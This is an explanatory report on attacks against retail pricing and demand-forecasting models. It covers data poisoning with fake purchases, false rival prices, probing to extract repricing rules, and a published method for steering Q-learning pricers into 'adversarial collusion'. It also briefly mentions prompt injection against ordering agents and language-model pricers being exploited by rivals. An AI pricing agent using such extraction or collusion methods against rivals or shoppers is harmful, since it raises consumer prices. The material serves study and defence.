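# Attacks on AI pricing and supply-chain models in retail

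## What do pricing and supply-chain models decide, and who could tamper with them?

Retailers use software to set prices and decide how much of each product to order. Some of that software follows fixed rules that a manager wrote. Much of the rest learns patterns from past sales, costs and competitors' prices, and uses them to choose a price or predict how many units will sell. An attack on such a system is a deliberate attempt to make it make bad decisions, to work out how it decides, or to disable it.

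*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces research on attacks of this sort to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Most of the work since then has been on spam filters, malware detectors and image recognition. Direct evidence from retail is thin, so it matters a good deal whether a finding comes from a theorem, which can prove an attack possible but not show that it has happened, or from a simulation, a deployed system, an accident or a confirmed attack.

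### From costs to a price

*Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) divides automated pricing into input data, rules that transform the data, and an output, with a monitoring loop around all three. The inputs can include prices, volumes, inventory and customer responsiveness, according to the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025). Suppose a large chain sells an electric kettle in its shops and online. The supplier charges $20, two rivals ask $29 and $30, 90 kettles are in stock, and the sales record shows how many sold at each past price. From these numbers the software calculates a price of $28, which the retailer publishes on its website and the shelf label. Shoppers' choices to buy or not go into the sales record, which helps set the next price. Running this cycle often, in response to demand, stock, costs or rivals' prices, is called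 dynamic pricing.

Outsiders supply most of those numbers. The cost comes from the supplier, and rivals' prices come from web pages the rivals control. Shoppers generate the sales, clicks and returns. If the retailer runs a marketplace, independent sellers post prices there. Even the retailer's own stock count depends on what suppliers delivered and what customers sent back.

*Anomaly Detection for an E-commerce Pricing System* (Ramakrishnan, Shaabani and colleagues, 2019) describes Walmart's online pricing system, which priced tens of millions of products using competitors' prices, distributor costs, marketplace prices and Walmart's own store prices. Many of the data sources were prone to error, and some were outside the company's control. An employee or distributor who enters a wrong cost can therefore change the selling price, and on a digital product such as a game code, the losses can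 mount within minutes. The paper addresses mistakes, but a forged cost entry would affect the price in the same way.

### From sales to a delivery

The second chain starts with the sales record, where the first ends. Software uses the record to produce a demand forecast, a prediction of how many kettles will sell in a given period. Replenishment then turns the forecast and the stock count into an order to a warehouse or supplier.

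An error in the sales forecast can cause a proportionally larger error in the order. Suppose the retailer wants to hold two weeks of expected sales plus 30 spare kettles. A forecast of 70 a week gives a target of 170, and with 90 already in stock the system orders 80. If false sales push the forecast to 100 a week, the target becomes 230 and the order 140. A 43% rise in the forecast has increased the order by 75%.

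Outsiders' data enters this chain through purchases, cancellations and returns, and through suppliers' delivery dates and reported shipments. A forecast may also use outside information such as the weather. An industry survey published by the chip maker NVIDIA includes the comment that AI lets retailers put many more factors into their forecasts and set stock by store rather than by region. That should make forecasts more accurate, but it may also make them easier to distort. Twenty false purchases would add 29% to the weekly sales of a store that sells 70 kettles a week, but 0.3% to those of a region that sells 7,000. A forecasting model that pools records from many stores would reduce the effect.

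Errors can also spread upstream to suppliers. Walmart's *Pricing*, an overview of its approach, describes proprietary systems that predict demand to guide where stock is placed, and others that help suppliers with their own forecasts and production schedules. If a supplier plans production around a retailer's overestimate of demand, it will make too much.

### Rules, models and agents

The simplest pricing software is a repricing rule, which sets a seller's price from rivals' prices. For example, a rule might set the price one per cent below the cheapest rival's, but never below a price floor of $22. An attacker can feed the rule a false rival price, but cannot corrupt its training because it has none.

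A statistical model uses past records to estimate how many kettles would sell at $26, $28 or $30, then picks the price that best serves the retailer's aim. It is vulnerable to tampering with those records. Forecasting software usually relies on statistical models too.

Other models experiment by trying several prices, measuring what sells, and shifting towards the prices that earn most. Japan's competition authority, whose 2021 study appears in *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions*, distinguishes this technique, reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to maximise profit, from automatic updating tools and machine learning that predicts demand. An experimenting model depends on honest reactions from shoppers, but some shoppers may fake theirs.

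Language-model agents are the newest of these systems. They read text, use other software and take actions, which could include negotiating with a supplier or placing an order. They are particularly vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text an agent reads so that the agent follows them.

Adoption figures for 2026 are imprecise, and few cover retailers alone. A 2016 study by Chen, Mislove and Wilson, cited by Spann and colleagues, found that a third of Amazon sellers of best-selling products probably used algorithmic pricing. In Britain, the Bank of England's *This time it's personal* draws on a survey of more than 1,600 firms that asked separately about simple pre-set rules. Among consumer businesses generally, the share with market-responsive pricing was 21% around the turn of 2026, and firms expected it to reach 31% within a year, according to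 Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England Examines How Global Financial and Lending Strategies Impact UK* (2026).

A 2025 survey by the consultancy Simon-Kucher covered 2,200 business leaders in 39 industries. Durbin and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, report that 28% of respondents used AI software for real-time price optimisation and 41% used it to gather market intelligence, including competitors' prices. The second figure is more relevant to manipulation because competitors can change the prices that such software gathers.

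Price experiments are harder to count. In one documented case, investigators from Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups found in 2025 that the grocery delivery company Instacart showed shoppers different prices for identical products at the same stores. Instacart said these were tests that assigned shoppers to groups at random, and later ended them. Randomised tests produce the data that an experimenting model learns from, whether or not such a model ran these.

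The surveys on AI agents come from companies that sell AI or advice about it. In an NVIDIA survey reported by ITPro, one in five respondents already had active agents, and another 21% expected to have them within a year. Deloitte, a consultancy, reports that 68% of retailers expect to adopt agents in the next 12 to 24 months. TCS, an IT services company, found slower progress among more than 800 retail executives, with 24% using AI for autonomous decisions and 85% yet to begin planning for systems of several agents. These figures cover agents or autonomous decisions of any sort, so the share of retailers whose agents set prices or place orders is probably well below one in five.

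The sources are less specific about forecasting and ordering. In its summary of NVIDIA's survey, the European Union platform EU Transition Pathways reports that 58% of retail and consumer goods organisations are already deploying AI, but it doesn't report how many let AI order stock.

### What retailers deny doing

Much of the public argument is about digital shelf labels, which let a shop change displayed prices without printing paper tags. Walmart plans to have them in all its US stores by the end of 2026, according to Modern Retail's *‘It’s not our approach’* (2026). Walmart (2024) wrote that a single store carries more than 120,000 products and makes thousands of price updates a week.

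Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, wrote in September 2026 that the company does not use the labels to raise prices based on the weather, the time of day or the individual shopper. *Walmart doubles down on pledge against AI-powered personalized pricing* (Compton, 2026) reports a broader promise that customer data and AI tools will not determine what an individual pays. *Walmart CEO addresses dynamic pricing concerns* (James, 2026) notes that some critics are unconvinced and point to a Walmart patent that they think leaves such pricing possible.

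The outside evidence so far tends to support Walmart's position. Durbin and D'Innocenzio mention researchers who tracked an unnamed grocery chain and found virtually no surge pricing after it installed electronic labels. They also quote Asa Farquhar of the retail software company Relex Solutions, who calls price changes during the day "exceedingly rare" in grocery and general merchandise. Shops typically update electronic labels on a schedule, often weekly. A weekly schedule leaves much more time to catch a manipulated price before shoppers see it than a website that recalculates prices in real time.

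A retailer can keep all its promises about weather, rush hours and personal data and still run automated pricing software that reacts to whatever its rivals publish. Walmart writes that public information online now lets it lower prices faster.

### The attackers

Five kinds of people have a motive to interfere, and their access differs a great deal.

| Attacker | What they can touch | What they stand to gain |
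|---|---|---|
| Rival seller | Its own published prices and listings; purchases it makes under other names | Customers, or a higher market price that it can profitably undercut |
| Shopper or reseller | Clicks, baskets, purchases, cancellations, returns | A low price, and stock to resell at a higher one |
| Supplier | Cost files, product details, delivery dates, reported shipments | Larger orders, or a better position against competing brands |
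| Insider | Prices, stock records, price floors and ceilings, training data, program code | Money through an accomplice, or revenge |
| Extortionist | Whatever computers and accounts a break-in opens | A ransom |

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by capability. Some attackers control part of the training data, some control the live data that a finished model receives, and some can only submit queries and see the answers. Stronger attackers control the model itself or its source code. Rivals and shoppers have limited forms of the first three capabilities through ordinary trading, without breaking into any system. An insider may have all of these capabilities. An extortionist only needs a way to lock the machines the model runs on, and doesn't have to know anything about the model.

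The taxonomy also separates attackers who can falsify the "label" on a training example, meaning the answer the model should learn, from attackers who can alter only the rest of the example. Someone who poisons a malware detector often cannot choose the label, because antivirus software assigns it. But a shopper can choose the label in a demand model, because it records whether a sale took place, which the shopper decides.

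### Four kinds of attack

The kettle can serve as the example for each kind. None of the kettle examples describes a real incident.

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that it learns something false. In NIST's definition, the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. A group of resellers might view the kettle many times at $28 without buying, then buy a few at $24. After the next training run, the model underestimates what honest shoppers would pay, the price falls, and the resellers stock up.

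In input manipulation, which NIST calls evasion, an attacker feeds false live data to a trained model so that it makes a wrong decision, without changing the model's training. For example, a rival might list a kettle it does not have at $21, and the retailer's software would cut the retailer's own price in response. Once the false listing is removed, the software's next price will be correct.

Real attackers tend to manipulate a model's inputs crudely. In a case study cited by Vassilev and colleagues, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing web page detector could not classify with confidence. They identified 100 as adversarial, and the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the optimisation methods common in academic research. Posting a false price on a web page to mislead a pricing model is about as simple as those image edits.

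In model extraction, the attacker learns how a model behaves by watching or probing its outputs. A rival could move its own kettle price up and down in small steps and record the retailer's responses until it knows the size of the discount and the price at which the retailer stops following. If the repricing rule has only one discount and one floor, a handful of price changes could reveal it. The taxonomy reports proofs by Jagielski and colleagues that exact extraction of a machine-learning model is impossible and that even building a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in general, but a rival needs only the model's reaction to one product. A shop also can't easily limit access to its outputs, since it has to show its prices to customers. Extraction is often a first step, because knowing the rule makes it easier to choose a false input.

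An availability attack, as the term is used here, makes a system unusable without changing what it has learned. If criminals encrypt the ordering software with ransomware, for example, kettle orders stop going out and shelves empty even though the forecast was good. The NIST term, availability breakdown, also includes poisoning so heavy that a model becomes useless for everyone, but it excludes ransomware because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying computer platform to traditional cybersecurity.

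### The feedback loop

The distinction between poisoning and input manipulation is less clear in retail practice than in a taxonomy. The rival's false $21 price is a live input on Monday, but by the following month it may also be in the training data, along with the sales the retailer made at the price it set in response. Pricing and ordering software affects the market and then learns from the results, so a wrong decision adds to the data used for later decisions.

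Suppose a manipulated forecast predicts sales of 40 kettles a week when 70 people want one. The store stocks 40, sells out on Thursday, and records 40 sales, so the forecast looks exactly right. Because the sales record omits the 30 people who found an empty shelf, a naive model will keep ordering too few kettles long after the attack ends. Retailers can correct for this by recording when a product was out of stock and estimating the lost sales, provided the stock count is accurate.

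People notice sooner when a forecast is too high, because unsold kettles pile up. The loop can still hide the cause, though. If the store clears the kettles with a discount, a model that ignores the price cut will treat the extra sales as demand at the normal price and order more.

Pricing models can get stuck in a similar way. A model that has drifted down to $24 collects sales data only at that price, so it gets no new evidence about demand at $28. A model that experiments with prices will eventually try $28 again and may return to it, unless the attackers are still there to distort the results. Frequent retraining makes a model absorb false data sooner, but the data's influence may also fade sooner once honest shoppers outnumber the fake ones.

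The NIST taxonomy lists confirmed attacks on continuously updated models, all from outside retail. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its release on Twitter in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Others submitted altered samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, and caused it to misclassify that family. In each case, the attackers created false data after the model's release and relied on later updates to train the model on it.

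Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs control over the training process. Shoppers already have a little of that control because their purchases are training data. But a purchase made to mislead the model ties up money, unlike a spam email, and all the honest purchases dilute its effect.

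## How can a rival seller exploit a pricing algorithm?

In April 2011 Amazon listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, for $23,698,655.93. Two booksellers' repricing rules had pushed the price up by reacting to each other. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out both rules by watching the page. Once a day, the seller profnath slightly undercut another seller, bordeebook, by setting its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged more because it did not have the book and needed a margin to buy profnath's copy if an order came in.

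The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so each full round raised both prices by nearly 27%. From the first prices Eisen saw, the arithmetic runs like this:

| | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| After one round | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| After two rounds | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

The last figure is within $2 of the price Eisen recorded, and eight more rounds bring it to $23.7 million. Even starting from $135, the same rules would reach that price in about 51 days. If the product of the two multipliers had been below 1, the prices would have fallen. A price ceiling in either rule would have stopped the increase, but neither seller seems to have set one.

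On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. The episode was an accident, but Eisen and the people he talked to had already started thinking about how to exploit prices they could predict to five significant digits.

Bordeebook's rule let profnath control bordeebook's price. If profnath had known this and thought a buyer would pay $150, it could have charged $150, confident that bordeebook would move to $190.59 and leave profnath with the cheapest new copy. When a seller's rule is to undercut a rival, the rival can also push that seller's price up by raising its own.

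Companies that sell repricing software have turned part of this idea into a product feature. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of real e-commerce data, found that firms cut their prices by 16.93% when they started using repricing tools. To escape the resulting price wars, the software companies developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to prompt competitors to raise theirs. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals' prices eventually rose by 11.4% after one seller adopted such a strategy. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (Light and Wang, 2026) notes that resets often happen at night, when sales are low.

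That is good evidence from a live market that one seller's software can lead another's to raise prices, although the resulting price cycles were relatively rare in the data. US regulators have accused Amazon of a similar practice with a tool called Project Nessie. Rival sellers' software may not be hard to lead. For a doctoral thesis, Bramante ran a custom repricing algorithm on a real online marketplace and found that commercial repricers were often less sophisticated than expected.

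### Mapping a learned algorithm

Unlike a rule with one multiplier, a learned algorithm can respond differently to every combination of prices, so a rival needs a systematic search to map its responses. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) built such a search in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets* and tested it in simulation against three pricing algorithms from earlier research.

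All three algorithms use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The software keeps a table of scores, one for each price it could charge next in each market situation. Here a situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers last charged. With 25 price steps there are 625 situations and 15,625 scores. Each score estimates the profit that would follow from that choice, with later profit counting for less. After every move the software updates the score it just used:

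new score = old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation − old score)

The learning rate α sets how far each experience shifts the score, and the discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts. One of the three algorithms uses α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. With those values, an old score of 2.00, a profit of 0.30 and a best next score of 2.10 give a new score of about 2.04. During training, the software sometimes picks a price at random to fill in the table. After training, it always picks the price with the highest score, so it always responds to the same pair of prices in the same way.

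Rocher and colleagues trained each algorithm against a copy of itself, then replaced the copy with an attacker that knew nothing about the algorithm. The attacker varied its own price, recorded how the algorithm reacted, and built a graph in which each point is a pair of prices. At each point, the algorithm's next price is fixed but the attacker can choose any of 25 prices, so 25 arrows lead out. When the attacker had tried every move from its current point, it took the shortest known route to the nearest untried move. It needed at most 1,753 steps to map every reachable point, which completed the model extraction.

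The attacker then looked for the loop in the graph with the highest average profit. Because the graph has a finite number of points and the victim is predictable, no strategy earns more in the long run than repeating that loop forever. For example, a loop that earns $100 and then $500 averages $300 per step, which beats staying at a price that earns $250 every time. After finding this loop, the attacker steered the victim onto it and kept it there.

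### What the attacker earned

The table gives average profit per step in a market where cost is zero and the highest price is 1. The victim's profit comes first in each pair.

| Victim's algorithm | How shoppers choose | Two copies of the algorithm | Attacker maximises its own profit | Attacker maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | Everyone buys from the cheapest seller | 0.002 and 0.003 | 0 and 0.600 | 0.300 each |
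| Klein | The cheapest seller gets all sales, but high prices put buyers off | 0.091 and 0.091 | 0 and 0.243 | 0.091 each |
| Calvano and colleagues | The cheaper seller gets more sales, but not all | 0.278 and 0.233 | 0.229 and 0.363 | 0.255 each |

In the first market the attacker got the victim to keep its price high, then charged slightly less and took every customer.

How much the victim lost depends on what its profit is compared with. Two copies of Tesauro and Kephart's algorithm compete away nearly all their profit, so that victim had almost no profit to lose. Klein's algorithm lost all its profit, and Calvano's lost 18%.

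A seller whose profit disappears will probably switch its software off. Rocher and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a second aim, which they call "adversarial collusion": to find the loop that maximises the average of both firms' profits. The victim hasn't agreed to collude and may not know that anything has happened, but it now earns a steady profit and has little reason to intervene. The attacker has to estimate the victim's profit, so it assumes that both firms have the same costs and attract customers in the same way.

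The attacker found the loop with the highest joint profit within 420 steps against Tesauro and Kephart's algorithm, 438 against Klein's and 1,451 against Calvano's. It couldn't be sure this loop was the best until it finished mapping, but against the first two algorithms it would typically have found the same loop if it had stopped halfway.

An attacker that shares the profit gives up between 30% and 63% of what it could have taken for itself. In the Klein and Calvano markets, the joint profit is no higher than two copies of the same algorithm reach without any attack, but the attack lets one firm bring about that result alone, whatever software it uses.

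As a compromise, the attacker can maximize its own profit while keeping the victim's profit within 0.04 of its earlier level. The attacker then earned 0.600, 0.186 and 0.360 in the three markets. Rocher and colleagues call this variant "unnoticeable", but that seems too strong. The profit of Klein's algorithm fell from 0.091 to 0.062, and most retailers would notice losing about a third of their profit on a product.

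### Who pays, and whether it is legal

Both kinds of attack raise prices for shoppers. Rocher and colleagues apply their results to example markets. In one, a drug costs €1 to supply and everyone buys from the cheapest seller. Shoppers pay €16 whether the attacker keeps all the profit or shares it. In another, a hotel room costs €50 to supply, and both hotels charge €83 under adversarial collusion. The baseline is a market where prices equal cost, which few real markets match, so the harm to shoppers would usually be smaller.

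Shoppers are sometimes better off when the attacker shares the profit with the victim than when it takes it all. In the example based on Klein's algorithm, the lowest price is €6 when the attacker splits the profit, compared with €12 when it takes everything.

Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, and here one firm acts alone. Rocher and colleagues point out that European court judgments give firms considerable freedom to set prices unilaterally, and that US Justice Department officials have suggested algorithmic collusion is legal without an agreement. That could change if the victim finds out, because in the European Union a seller that knows a rival is steering its algorithm might be taking part in a "concerted practice", which is illegal. This is awkward for the victim, since the attack may be raising its profits. An attacker with a dominant market position might also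 be abusing that position.

The attacker's intent may not matter much for the wider problem. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that a single firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices without coordination, and that this is in some respects a more serious threat than collusion because it can arise in more kinds of market.

### Would it work outside a simulation?

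Time is the first obstacle. Rocher and colleagues consider a few hundred steps quick because some Amazon sellers' algorithms update prices hundreds or thousands of times a day. If the software reacts every five minutes, 420 steps take 35 hours and 1,451 take five days. But profnath's rule ran once a day, and at that speed the same searches take 14 months and almost four years. Even the shorter search would take eight years against a grocer that updates its electronic shelf labels weekly. The full method therefore threatens fast online marketplaces far more than shops, although an attacker facing a simple rule doesn't need it.

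The simulated shoppers are also perfectly predictable. Light and Wang model sellers in more realistic conditions, with random swings in demand and only a partial view of rivals' prices. An Amazon seller, for example, may not see the prices of competitors on other platforms or in local shops. Random demand does little damage to the attacker's map, because posted prices are public and exact, but it makes the profit at each point harder to measure. The attacker would therefore have to visit promising points many times.

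Hidden inputs are probably a bigger problem. If the victim's software also reacts to its stock, its costs or a third shop, the same two prices will not always draw the same response, and the graph becomes unreliable. *Pricing with algorithms* (2022), a theoretical paper in which sellers probe a rival with a short sequence of prices, notes that some algorithms may change permanently in response to a probe. If one undercut sets off an endless price war, the probing seller can test that response only once.

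More competitors slow the search, because each one multiplies the number of price combinations by 25, from 625 with two firms to 15,625 with three. Rocher and colleagues tested three firms, two of them victims using the same algorithm, and the attacker still earned 0.280, 0.238 and 0.277 when it maximised its own profit. Adversarial collusion worked less well. In the Tesauro and Kephart market it earned the attacker only 0.020, a fourteenth of what it could earn by maximising its own profit, so the attacker would have little reason to collude.

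The most important assumption is that the victim's algorithm does not adapt during the attack. Q-learning is too slow to learn in a live market, so firms often deploy such algorithms with a strategy fixed after training. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment on handing pricing to software, also used a Q-learning algorithm that had stopped learning before it met its opponents.

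When Rocher and colleagues let the victim retrain against the attacker, the victim recovered profits, at least for a while. They then let both sides take turns over ten rounds. Against Tesauro and Kephart's algorithm, the attacker did well for three rounds before both firms ended up with almost nothing. Klein's algorithm regained some profit each time it retrained, but the attacker won again each time it mapped the algorithm again. Profits tended to decline, so an attacker can't count on its gains lasting.

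Retraining isn't a quick remedy, though. Klein's algorithm trained for 10 million steps, which would take 95 years at one price every five minutes, so a retailer would have to retrain in a simulation that includes a good imitation of the attacker. By contrast, a manager who notices the problem can set a fixed price in minutes.

### Rivals that are still learning

Software that keeps learning is harder to map, but a rival can influence what it learns. Rocher and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could adjust its prices during the victim's training so that the victim learns to charge high prices permanently. This would be data poisoning using real prices, without false purchases.

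In *Strategizing against Q-learners*, Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024) work out how far an opponent who knew the learning algorithm could exploit a Q-learner, though few rivals would know that much about each other's software. They treat the learner's table of scores as a state that the opponent can steer, and calculate the opponent's best sequence of moves.

A rival might also exploit a retailer's price experiments. Suppose a retailer raises its kettle from $28 to $30 for a test, and a rival it isn't tracking raises its own price by $2 at the same time. Few shoppers switch, so the retailer concludes that they barely mind paying more. Light and Wang prove that when sellers see only their own prices and sales, experiments that move together can lead to prices above the normal competitive level. The sellers in their model synchronize unintentionally, for example because shared software updates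 many prices at once. A rival that worked out a retailer's testing schedule could presumably do this on purpose.

A firm might also gain by using an algorithm that learns more slowly. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms whose algorithms start with high prices and gradually learn to undercut each other. Each firm chooses its algorithm's learning speed in advance. A fast learner takes customers sooner, but in some markets its low prices also make the rival's algorithm learn to cut prices faster, which ends the profitable period early. In one numerical example, the rival learns at a speed of 1 and the firm does best at about 0.91. However, faster learning is always more profitable in markets where a firm gains more by undercutting a high-priced rival than by matching a low-priced one. These mathematical results apply to a market with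 only two prices. They show that firms can have an incentive to slow their algorithms' learning, but they aren't evidence that firms do so.

### Language models as attackers and targets

An attacker may now be able to use a general-purpose language model instead of a purpose-built search. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested such models in simulated markets where the cheapest seller takes all the sales. In one set-up, the model received a summary of its own results every 25 periods and chose a probability for each price. It never saw the rival's price. It took 71% to 72% of the industry's profit over 2,000 periods against each of four standard learning algorithms.

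The language model won by adapting faster than the learning algorithms it competed against. Such algorithms can need between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle, and the language model kept undercutting them while they were still experimenting with high prices. Shoppers kept 72% to 84% of the total gains from trade, compared with 15% when two copies of a differently configured language-model agent faced each other and held prices high.

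That second kind of agent set a price every period and could see the rival's past prices. Bichler and colleagues ran it against a simple rule that raises its price one step after a sale and lowers it one step after no sale. From the third period, the agent matched the rule's price exactly. Tied sellers split the customers, so the rule made a sale and raised its price, and the agent followed. Both reached the price ceiling in period 21 and stayed there, sharing the profit equally. The outcome closely resembles adversarial collusion and took 21 periods instead of several hundred, but the victim was far simpler and the result comes from a single run. Against a rule that always undercuts the last price it saw, the agent captured most of the profit.

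The agent's advantage largely disappeared against learners that use its published price to calculate what they would have earned at every other price. One such learner priced a step or two below the agent's high prices and took 71% of the profit over 300 periods. A retailer that uses public price data this way may therefore be much harder to exploit than one whose software learns only from its own sales. But the calculation requires a good model of demand, which the simulation supplied and a real retailer would have to estimate.

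Rivals can also exploit language models that set prices. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small models to set prices against different scripted rivals, then tested how they responded to being undercut. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high, but they did not react to a 10% undercut, so the cut was profitable. Models trained against a rival that repeatedly undercut them learned to match each cut. They never learned to respond with the costly price war that would have deterred undercutting, because they hardly ever tried one.

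Matching gives only partial protection. When Tran and Yu paired these models with copies of themselves, price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, while cuts of 20% lost money. The models also followed price rises, so a rival could probably lead them to higher prices as easily as it could lead a simple rule. Larger models without special training were mostly no better at punishing a rival for undercutting them. Of the nine that Tran and Yu tested on pricing, only GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, clearly retaliated, matching a 10% cut in full. Several others wrote about price wars or retaliation in their notes but didn't retaliate.

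## How much can false purchase signals mislead a model that learns prices?

The simplest model of price learning has one product, unlimited stock and buyers who all value the product at the same amount, v*, which the seller doesn't know. In each of T rounds, the seller posts a price between 0 and 1, and a buyer buys if the price is no higher than v*. The seller sees only whether a sale happened. Kalupahana, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) use this model in *Toward Optimal Regret in Robust Pricing* to prove limits on the harm that false sales records can do.

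A seller who knew v* would charge exactly that every time and earn T·v*. Regret is the gap between this ideal and what the seller really earns:

regret = T·v* − total revenue

A price that is 0.01 too low costs the seller 0.01, but a price that is 0.01 too high costs it the whole sale.

Suppose v* is 0.70 and there are 10,000 rounds, so the ideal revenue is 7,000. If 1 stands for $40, v* is $28, as in the kettle example. The seller can find v* by binary search, posting the middle of the remaining range each round and moving up after a sale or down after a refusal. With accurate records, the seller posts 0.50 (sale), 0.75 (no sale) and 0.625 (sale), and keeps narrowing the range around 0.70. After 14 rounds the range is narrower than 1/10,000, and the seller posts its lower end from then on. The total regret is about 6.

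Now suppose the first sale, at 0.50, is recorded as "no sale". The search discards every price above 0.50 and tries 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on. All of these prices sell, so nothing in the later records contradicts the error. The price settles just below 0.50, and the seller loses about 0.20 a round. Over 10,000 rounds, the one false record costs the seller about 2,000 of the possible 7,000, or $80,000 of $280,000 in the kettle example.

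### Checking the range again

To fix this, Kalupahana and colleagues propose rechecking both ends of the range before each new step. If the range is right, the product should sell at the lower end and not at the upper end. In the example, the false record leaves a range of 0 to 0.50. The seller posts 0.50 again and gets a sale, which could not happen if buyers valued the product at less than 0.50. The seller therefore returns to the previous range, 0 to 1, tries 0.50 once more and moves up. With these checks, the false record costs the seller at most 2.5 instead of 2,000.

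An attacker could falsify the recheck too, but would need another false record for each further recheck. The proof measures how many steps the search is from the correct final range. For T rounds, the search starts about log T steps away, or 13 or 14 steps when T is 10,000 (logarithms here are to base 2 unless stated otherwise). A step with a true record brings the search one step closer, and a step with a false record takes it at most one step further away, so each false record undoes roughly one step of progress.

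The seller also has to decide when to stop checking. If it knows that an attacker can falsify at most C records, it can check the final range C + 1 times. A wrong range fails every honest check, so a range that passes all C + 1 checks must be right. The seller then posts its lower end as the price in every remaining round and loses at most 1 in total.

A seller who doesn't know C can never be certain that its price range is right. Only a test of the upper end can expose a range that is too low, because the lower end of such a range always sells. But every test of the upper end loses a sale if the range is right. Kalupahana and colleagues therefore have the seller test the upper end at random, and less often the longer the range keeps passing these tests.

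### The corruption budget

C is the corruption budget, the largest number of observations an attacker can falsify. The attacker in this model can turn a sale into a refusal or a refusal into a sale, and can choose when to do so after seeing everything that has happened so far.

A deterministic seller, meaning one that always posts the same price after the same records, cannot avoid a loss proportional to C. The proof compares a market where v* is 1/3 with one where it is 2/3. In the 2/3 market, the attacker falsifies the first C records to match what the 1/3 market would have produced honestly, so the seller posts the same prices in both. Any price up to 1/3 loses at least 1/3 a round in the 2/3 market, and any higher price loses 1/3 a round in the 1/3 market because it makes no sale. After C rounds the two regrets add up to at least C/3, so one of them is at least C/6. With 300 false records,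 an attacker can cost the seller at least 50. Choosing prices at random doesn't help on average, because the seller still can't tell the markets apart.

### From multiplying to adding

With honest records, a pricing model loses very little revenue while it learns. Kleinberg and Leighton showed in 2003 that the lowest possible regret, or lost revenue, grows only as log log T, which is about 4 for 10,000 rounds. Later researchers asked whether false records add to this loss or multiply it.

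*Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents* (Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantees against responses that are arbitrarily wrong. It covers prices that depend on d features of a product, such as the location and cleanliness of an Airbnb apartment. The method rules out a possible valuation only when more responses contradict it than an attacker could have falsified. This keeps false responses from eliminating the true valuation, but it slows learning, and the resulting regret scales with the product of C, d³ and a power of log T.

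*Robust Contextual Pricing* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2025) reduced the regret to C·d·log log T with a simpler method. The seller runs C + 1 copies of an ordinary learning algorithm and posts the highest price that any copy suggests. It updates the copy that suggested the price after a refusal, and a random copy after a sale. Each record reaches only one copy, so C false records can spoil at most C copies, leaving at least one clean. If the highest price sells, the seller earns at least as much as it would have at the clean copy's price. If it doesn't sell, the copy that suggested it moves closer to the limit on refusals at which the seller drops it. But each copy can make its own costly mistakes before the seller drops it, so C still multiplies the regret.

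Gupta and colleagues also proved that no deterministic seller can guarantee regret of order C + log log T. But they achieved regret of order C + log T for a "cautious buyer", who may refuse a price below v* up to C times but never buys at a price above v*. This covers the cheapest attack on a retailer, since refusing costs nothing to someone who never wanted the product.

Kalupahana and colleagues reached a bound of C + log T for false records in both directions when the seller knows C. When the seller doesn't know C, their bound is C + log² T. The log² T term is the square of log T, or about 177 for 10,000 rounds.

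### Prices that depend on product features

Endpoint checks work because the seller can post the same price for the same product again. If the seller offers a different kettle each round, with its own capacity, power and brand, a sale today gives little direct evidence about the price tested yesterday.

*Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, July 2026) extended the additive result to this case. In its model, a product's value is a weighted sum of its features, with weights the seller doesn't know. The seller sorts its evidence into separate sets and waits until it can estimate the new product's value from every set. It then calculates a lower limit from each set, ranks these limits, and picks one from the middle.

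For example, suppose at most one set can be wrong and the seller keeps three. For a product worth 0.70, the two honest sets give limits just below 0.70. If the wrong set gives 0.93 or 0.42, its limit is the largest or smallest of the three, and the second-largest is still just below 0.70. In the full method, the seller keeps more than 2C + 1 sets because some honest records are misleading too, since the seller can't tell from a sale how close the price was to the buyer's valuation.

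The table compares the bounds, leaving out constant multipliers and the seller's chosen confidence level.

| | Seller knows C | Seller doesn't know C |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | C·d³·log² T | (C + log T)·d³·log² T |
| Gupta and colleagues | C·d·log log T | (C + log T)·d·log log T |
| Kalupahana and colleagues (no features) | C + log T | C + log² T |
| Castiglioni and Stradi | C·d + d²·log T | C·d + d²·log T + d·log² T |

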